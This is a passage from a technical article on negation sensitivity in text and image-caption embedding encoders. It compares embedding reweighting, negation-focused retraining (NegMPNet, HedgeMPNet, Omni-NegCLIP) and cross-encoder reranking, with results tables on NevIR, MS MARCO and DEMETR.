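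One way to find the weights is to collect sentences, each with a paraphrase and a negation, then adjust the weights until the paraphrases score higher than the negations. An MPNet embedding has 768 positions, so this method fits only 768 numbers, compared with roughly 110 million in the encoder, and needs little data and almost no computing time. Stored embeddings remain usable because a program can apply the weights to them later.

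The main advantage of reweighting embeddings is that each task can use its own balance between topic and negation, whereas a retrained encoder applies the same balance to every task. A search engine can leave all the weights at 1 with no loss in performance, while a duplicate filter can apply other weights to the same embeddings.

Reweighting can only amplify information the embedding already contains, and only if that information sits in particular positions. Opitz and Frank found almost no such positions in a MiniLM encoder. If negation lies along a direction that spans hundreds of positions, giving some of them more weight also amplifies whatever else they encode. A method that first rotates the embedding could isolate such a direction, but it would have many more parameters to fit. *DEO* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) also avoids retraining, and optimizes embeddings directly for searches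 with negations and exclusions.

### Do the gains carry over?

Anschütz and colleagues take NegMPNet's stronger response to antonyms as a sign that it learned more than the presence of "not". But that response may come from its training examples, since most of its negated pairs came from refutations that often use antonyms. Its large improvement on the medical statements in M3 is better evidence. NegMPNet had trained on encyclopedia claims, online reviews and translations, so what it learned about simple negation seems to carry over to a new domain.

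NegMPNet's training did not carry over to exclusion, and on ExcluIR it scored below the 50% expected from guessing. HedgeMPNet gained about four points on ExcluIR, although "apart from" is not one of the four kinds of negation in its training data. Truong and colleagues credit the variety of the training data more than its quantity, and their encoder still scored higher than others trained on similar amounts of data.

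A small result from Anschütz and colleagues also suggests that varied negations help. They retrained their text-quality measure several times, leaving out one source of training data each time. Its response to negation fell from 0.93 to 0.82 when they removed 7,475 examples based on the tool's negations, and to 0.74 when they removed just 281 examples from the test of varied negations. Each score comes from a single training run, so the exact differences may not hold up.

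Petcu and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They had GPT-4o-mini write search examples for every kind of negation in their taxonomy, trained the question-answer MPNet encoder on them, and tested it on NevIR:

| Training data | Passes | NevIR | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR's own | 1 | 12% | 0.35 |
| NevIR's own | 6 | 51% | 0.17 |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 34% | 0.33 |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 38% | 0.07 |
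| Both | 1 | 36% | 0.26 |
| Both | 6 | 52% | 0.03 |

After one pass, training on the varied examples had improved the encoder's NevIR score more than training on NevIR's own examples had, and ordinary search was still nearly as good as before. Further passes added little to the score and made ordinary search much worse, so stopping early matters at least as much as the choice of data. The varied examples are also noisy, since people asked to match the queries in them with the right documents got only about 66% of pairs completely right.

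Work on image-caption encoders is moving towards training differently for different kinds of negation. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) uses one set of losses for captions that deny something the picture shows, and another for captions that correctly mention something missing from it. It focuses training on the text encoder's early layers, which learned negation better than the later ones. However, in *Know-Thy-Not*, Kim, Choi and colleagues describe the gains from retraining on negated captions as often marginal.

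### Sensitive to "not", stable without "the"?

An encoder that has learned to react to one small word might start reacting to others. No 2026 study appears to have put a negation-trained encoder through a controlled deletion test, and the nearest evidence is still the DEMETR results for NegMPNet. The numbers show how much the similarity score dropped after each edit:

| Edit | Original MPNet | NegMPNet |
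|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Conjunction removed | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Adjective or adverb removed | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Verb removed | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Noun removed | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Name removed | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Removing a conjunction mattered as little after the training as before, and NegMPNet also behaved much like the original encoder in a second test that removed more and more words. Both results fit the way the tool makes its examples. When it removes "never" from a sentence, the deletion counts as a change of meaning in training, whereas in training on random deletions it counts as harmless.

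The last two rows are more worrying because they show that NegMPNet became less sensitive to missing and wrong names. This may be because names usually appear in both the paraphrase and the negation, so they don't help to tell the two apart. The reduced sensitivity could explain part of the model's decline in search. Training on NevIR did similar damage to name matching.

DEMETR compares a translation with a differently worded reference, so it doesn't measure how far a deletion moves a sentence from its original. The test proposed earlier, which deletes "that" and "not" from the same sentences, would measure this. Anschütz and colleagues have published NegMPNet, so anyone could run that test on it.

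### Retraining compared with a second check

The alternative is to leave the encoder unchanged and have a cross-encoder rerank its top candidates. Without further training, the Jina reranker did better on NevIR than both HedgeMPNet and the bi-encoders trained on NevIR itself.

Training on negation can also make cross-encoders worse at general retrieval. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained MonoT5-base on NevIR and kept the version with the best negation score, it scored 0.16 on MS MARCO. Choosing a version that balanced the two tests raised the MS MARCO score to 0.30 without lowering NevIR accuracy. The bi-encoder version chosen the same way scored 0.20 on MS MARCO. Worse general retrieval also does less harm in a reranker than in a bi-encoder, because the first search still determines which documents the reranker receives.

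The first search doesn't need to handle negation, as long as it finds the right document along with its near-copy, as it usually did for Bian and colleagues. Checking 20 candidates then takes 20 runs of the cross-encoder per query, whereas a retrained encoder adds no computation to a search. Rewriting the query also adds work. Kim, Myung and Han write that *E-SENS* needs an extra step to split the query, an extra score and a reordering of the results, and they warn that the method depends on splitting the query correctly.

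Cross-encoders can respond crudely to "not", however. In the original NevIR study, when cross-encoders and models trained on NLI data chose the same document for both queries, they strongly favoured the one with the negation. Other bi-encoders showed little preference.

Retraining makes more sense when a program uses the vector itself and has no pairs to compare, as when a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative. On Amazon reviews, such a classifier's accuracy rose from 67.1% with the original MPNet embeddings to 86.1% with NegMPNet's.
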